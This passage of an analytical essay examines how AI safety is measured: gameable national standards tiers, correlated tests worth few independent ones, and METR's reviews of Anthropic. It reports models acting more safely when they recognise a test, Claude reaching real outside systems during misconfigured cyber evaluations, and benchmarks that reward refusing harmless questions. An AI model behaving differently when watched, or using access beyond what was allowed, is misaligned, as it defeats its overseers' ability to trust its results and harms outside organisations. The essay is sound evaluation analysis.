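- is a participating member of the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI;
- has a certification or testing scheme for AI;
- has published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024; and
- has a public strategy or work plan for AI standards.

The appendix gives the conditions for each tier, from which one can work out an easy way to meet them.

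| Tier | Condition | An easy way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Fails the test for C | Do nothing |
| C | Any item except the fourth | Publish a work plan |
| B | A national standard and one other item | Also adopt an international glossary of AI terms |
| A | A national standard, membership and one other item | Also join the subcommittee |
| S | All five | Also set up a voluntary testing scheme and adopt a second standard |

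A country with nothing could therefore reach tier A with a glossary, a work plan and a seat on a committee. None of its standards would have to concern safety, and nobody would have to use them. (The last row includes a second standard because the appendix doesn't let one fact count twice within an indicator.)

These steps aren't necessarily gaming. A small country may do better to copy an international standard than to write its own, since its firms then face the same requirements at home and abroad. China's 40-odd new national standards earn it no more credit than two would, so a country gains nothing by splitting its standards into smaller ones. But every item in the indicator concerns output or the organisation of standards work, so a country could reach even tier S with standards that firms ignore.

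The indicator for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, has a similar gap. A country reaches tier A if its institutions have published red-team results for a specific model, along with an evaluation of a complete system or an AI agent. Two papers from a university might be enough. The criteria in the appendix don't cover how good the tests were or whether a developer fixed anything afterwards.

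Other indicators are harder to satisfy with documents. To reach tier A for control over deployment, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. About two-thirds of the countries reached S or A for standards, but only about one-fifth reached them for deployment control. This may be because standards are easier to produce than working controls, but the two indicators also have different conditions, and a country where no system needed such action would miss tier A.

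The assessors searched public sources and recorded "no" if they found no evidence. A government could therefore improve its results by publishing records of what it already does, which would help outsiders but wouldn't by itself make anyone safer. The assessors also credited France, Germany and Italy with directly applicable EU regulations, so one such regulation can improve the results of all three countries.

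Governments have little reason to exploit any of this unless an index ranks them. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) announced that a Chinese research centre had released such an index in July 2026, with China second after the United States. If ministers start to compare their countries' ranks from year to year, they might compete as Chinese mayors did over patent filings.

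### Why twenty tests can be worth about two

Suppose several tests all measure the same thing, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Each result is wrong by some random amount, of the same typical size for every test, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of r. The average of n such tests is then as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

tests whose errors are unrelated. Averaging cancels the part of the error that differs between tests, but not the part they share. For 20 tests with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives

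20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 ≈ 1.9.

| Number of tests | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

Adding tests can't raise the effective number of independent tests above 1/r, where r is the correlation between the tests' errors. When r is 0.5, that limit is 2. If a single test is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of 20 tests with unrelated errors is typically wrong by about 2.2 points, but the average of 20 tests with a correlation of 0.5 is wrong by about 7.2. The average of two tests with unrelated errors would be slightly more accurate than the average of those 20 correlated tests.

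The 0.5 is an illustration, and the true figure surely varies between sets of tests. It also refers to the tests' errors, not their scores. Two good tests of honesty should rank models in much the same order because some models are more honest than others. The formula also doesn't apply to tests of different dangers. A developer that has already run 20 tests on biology still learns a good deal from its first test of hacking ability.

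### Errors that tests share

Some shared errors come from how researchers design benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing to check whether each measured what its designers said it did. Many benchmarks used vague or disputed definitions of qualities such as safety, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. If ten benchmarks for "harmlessness" all treat a refusal as a safe answer, they will all overrate a model that refuses harmless questions.

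Safety scores can also rise because models become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on ordinary ability tests into one score per model, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for two well-known benchmarks, one on truthfulness and one on ethical judgement, so a developer could report progress on both by training a larger model. Other safety benchmarks correlated weakly or negatively with general ability. These correlations can help in choosing safety tests, because a test that closely tracks general ability adds little to a system card that already includes an ability score.

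The most troublesome shared error arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, including tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well over a year old, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

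A model that recognises a test may not behave any differently, but Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited their written reasoning to add the idea that they were being tested, and more when the researchers removed it. A model like this would look safer than it is on every test it recognised.

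People who build tests can also repeat one mistake across many of them. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. More evaluations from that partner with the same fault would have raised the total while increasing the danger.

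Anthropic's first search for such incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further case as serious. The wider search was more useful than rescanning the first 141,000 would have been, because it covered transcripts that the first scan had left out.

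### What METR learned from Anthropic's documents

METR has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times in 2026. Each review would count as one outside evaluation, but the reviews differed in what METR could see and how much it agreed with Anthropic.

| Month | Subject | What METR could use | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Models' awareness of tests may weaken the evidence |
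| May | Automated research | Report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report doesn't establish it |
| October | Misaligned models | Internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, mainly because abilities are limited |
| November | Automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but models may have passed a warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. A count of favourable reviews would include this one but leave out METR's reservation about the report.

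The October review shows how much a reader can learn without running a test. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based the review solely on the internal version of the August report, before METR had the deeper access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions.

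Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

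More tests of the same kind would not have removed these doubts. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that half of such models recognise every test and pass. The other half fail each test 80% of the time, while safe models always pass. After one pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

(0.05 + 0.05 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.96 ≈ 6.3%.

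After 20 passes the figure is about 5.3%, and further passes leave it there. Most of the reduction came from the first test. Lowering the figure further would require a different kind of evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour when it had no reason to suspect a test, or a method for reading its internal workings.

Test results were also only part of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which rests on eight claims. These include claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that safeguards would probably stop various kinds of harm, and that the company has thought of the relevant threats. A hundred more behaviour tests would do little to support the last claim. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

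When evaluators get greater access, the public may not see all the evidence they saw. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on extensive internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence had been redacted. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, but they know more than they would from Anthropic's report alone.

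Some people don't think METR has earned that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any power it has, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with employees of AI labs. The objection about power seems to me too strong to dismiss, since Anthropic decides what access METR gets. The published reviews are evidence that METR isn't merely friendly, but they can't show what it would do if it had to announce that the risk was high.

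### Six companies and a deadline of 31 December

On 29 September 2026 six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five steps.

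| Deadline | Step | What a tally can verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | The team exists | Its size and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name | Access, independence and right to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The document and its dates | Whether the controls are any good |
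| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The company's word that they exist | Whether staff and systems follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether it met, if the company discloses this | Whether the meeting changed anything |

Under the agreement, six companies each promised to take five steps, making 30 in total. By February the White House could announce that the companies had completed all 30 before any auditor had reported, because the agreement sets no date for finishing an audit. The last step is weaker still, since it only commits a company to aim to hold a meeting.

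The dates probably change little for some companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", and Anthropic was already giving a METR team employee-like access by mid-October and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Google, Meta and OpenAI had some experience of outside scrutiny too, having taken part with Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That study was a single exercise, so a permanent auditor could still be a real change for these three companies.

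Internal standards for safety controls are the hardest step to check from outside. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that are supposed to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with Anthropic's contractors until April 2026, which left about 133 million conversations unfiltered. Throughout those 11 months, a count of companies with such filters would have correctly included Anthropic. The gap became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. An auditor with the right access might have found it sooner by checking where the filters ran instead of whether they existed.

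Counts and deadlines can still set a useful minimum. Signatories had no public deadline before December, but from 1 January a company without a safety team or an auditor will have missed one, and journalists can report that without technical knowledge. The Seoul promise worked similarly. A reader who can't judge a safety policy can still see that a company hasn't published one, and critics like Calvin could not object to a weaker version without an earlier one to compare it with. The World Internet Conference's tiers also show gaps. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, which is useful to know even if the tiers for standards are easy to reach.

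This argument is strongest for companies and countries that have done nothing, and it supports a minimum for each of them rather than a large total. One auditor at each of six companies is a better goal than six auditors in all, because Anthropic could have met half of that total on its own. The argument also doesn't justify limiting targets to hiring. A further deadline for publishing each auditor's findings, with a list of the records the auditor saw and a note of anything the company cut, would be just as easy to check and would show whether the auditor had been able to do the job.
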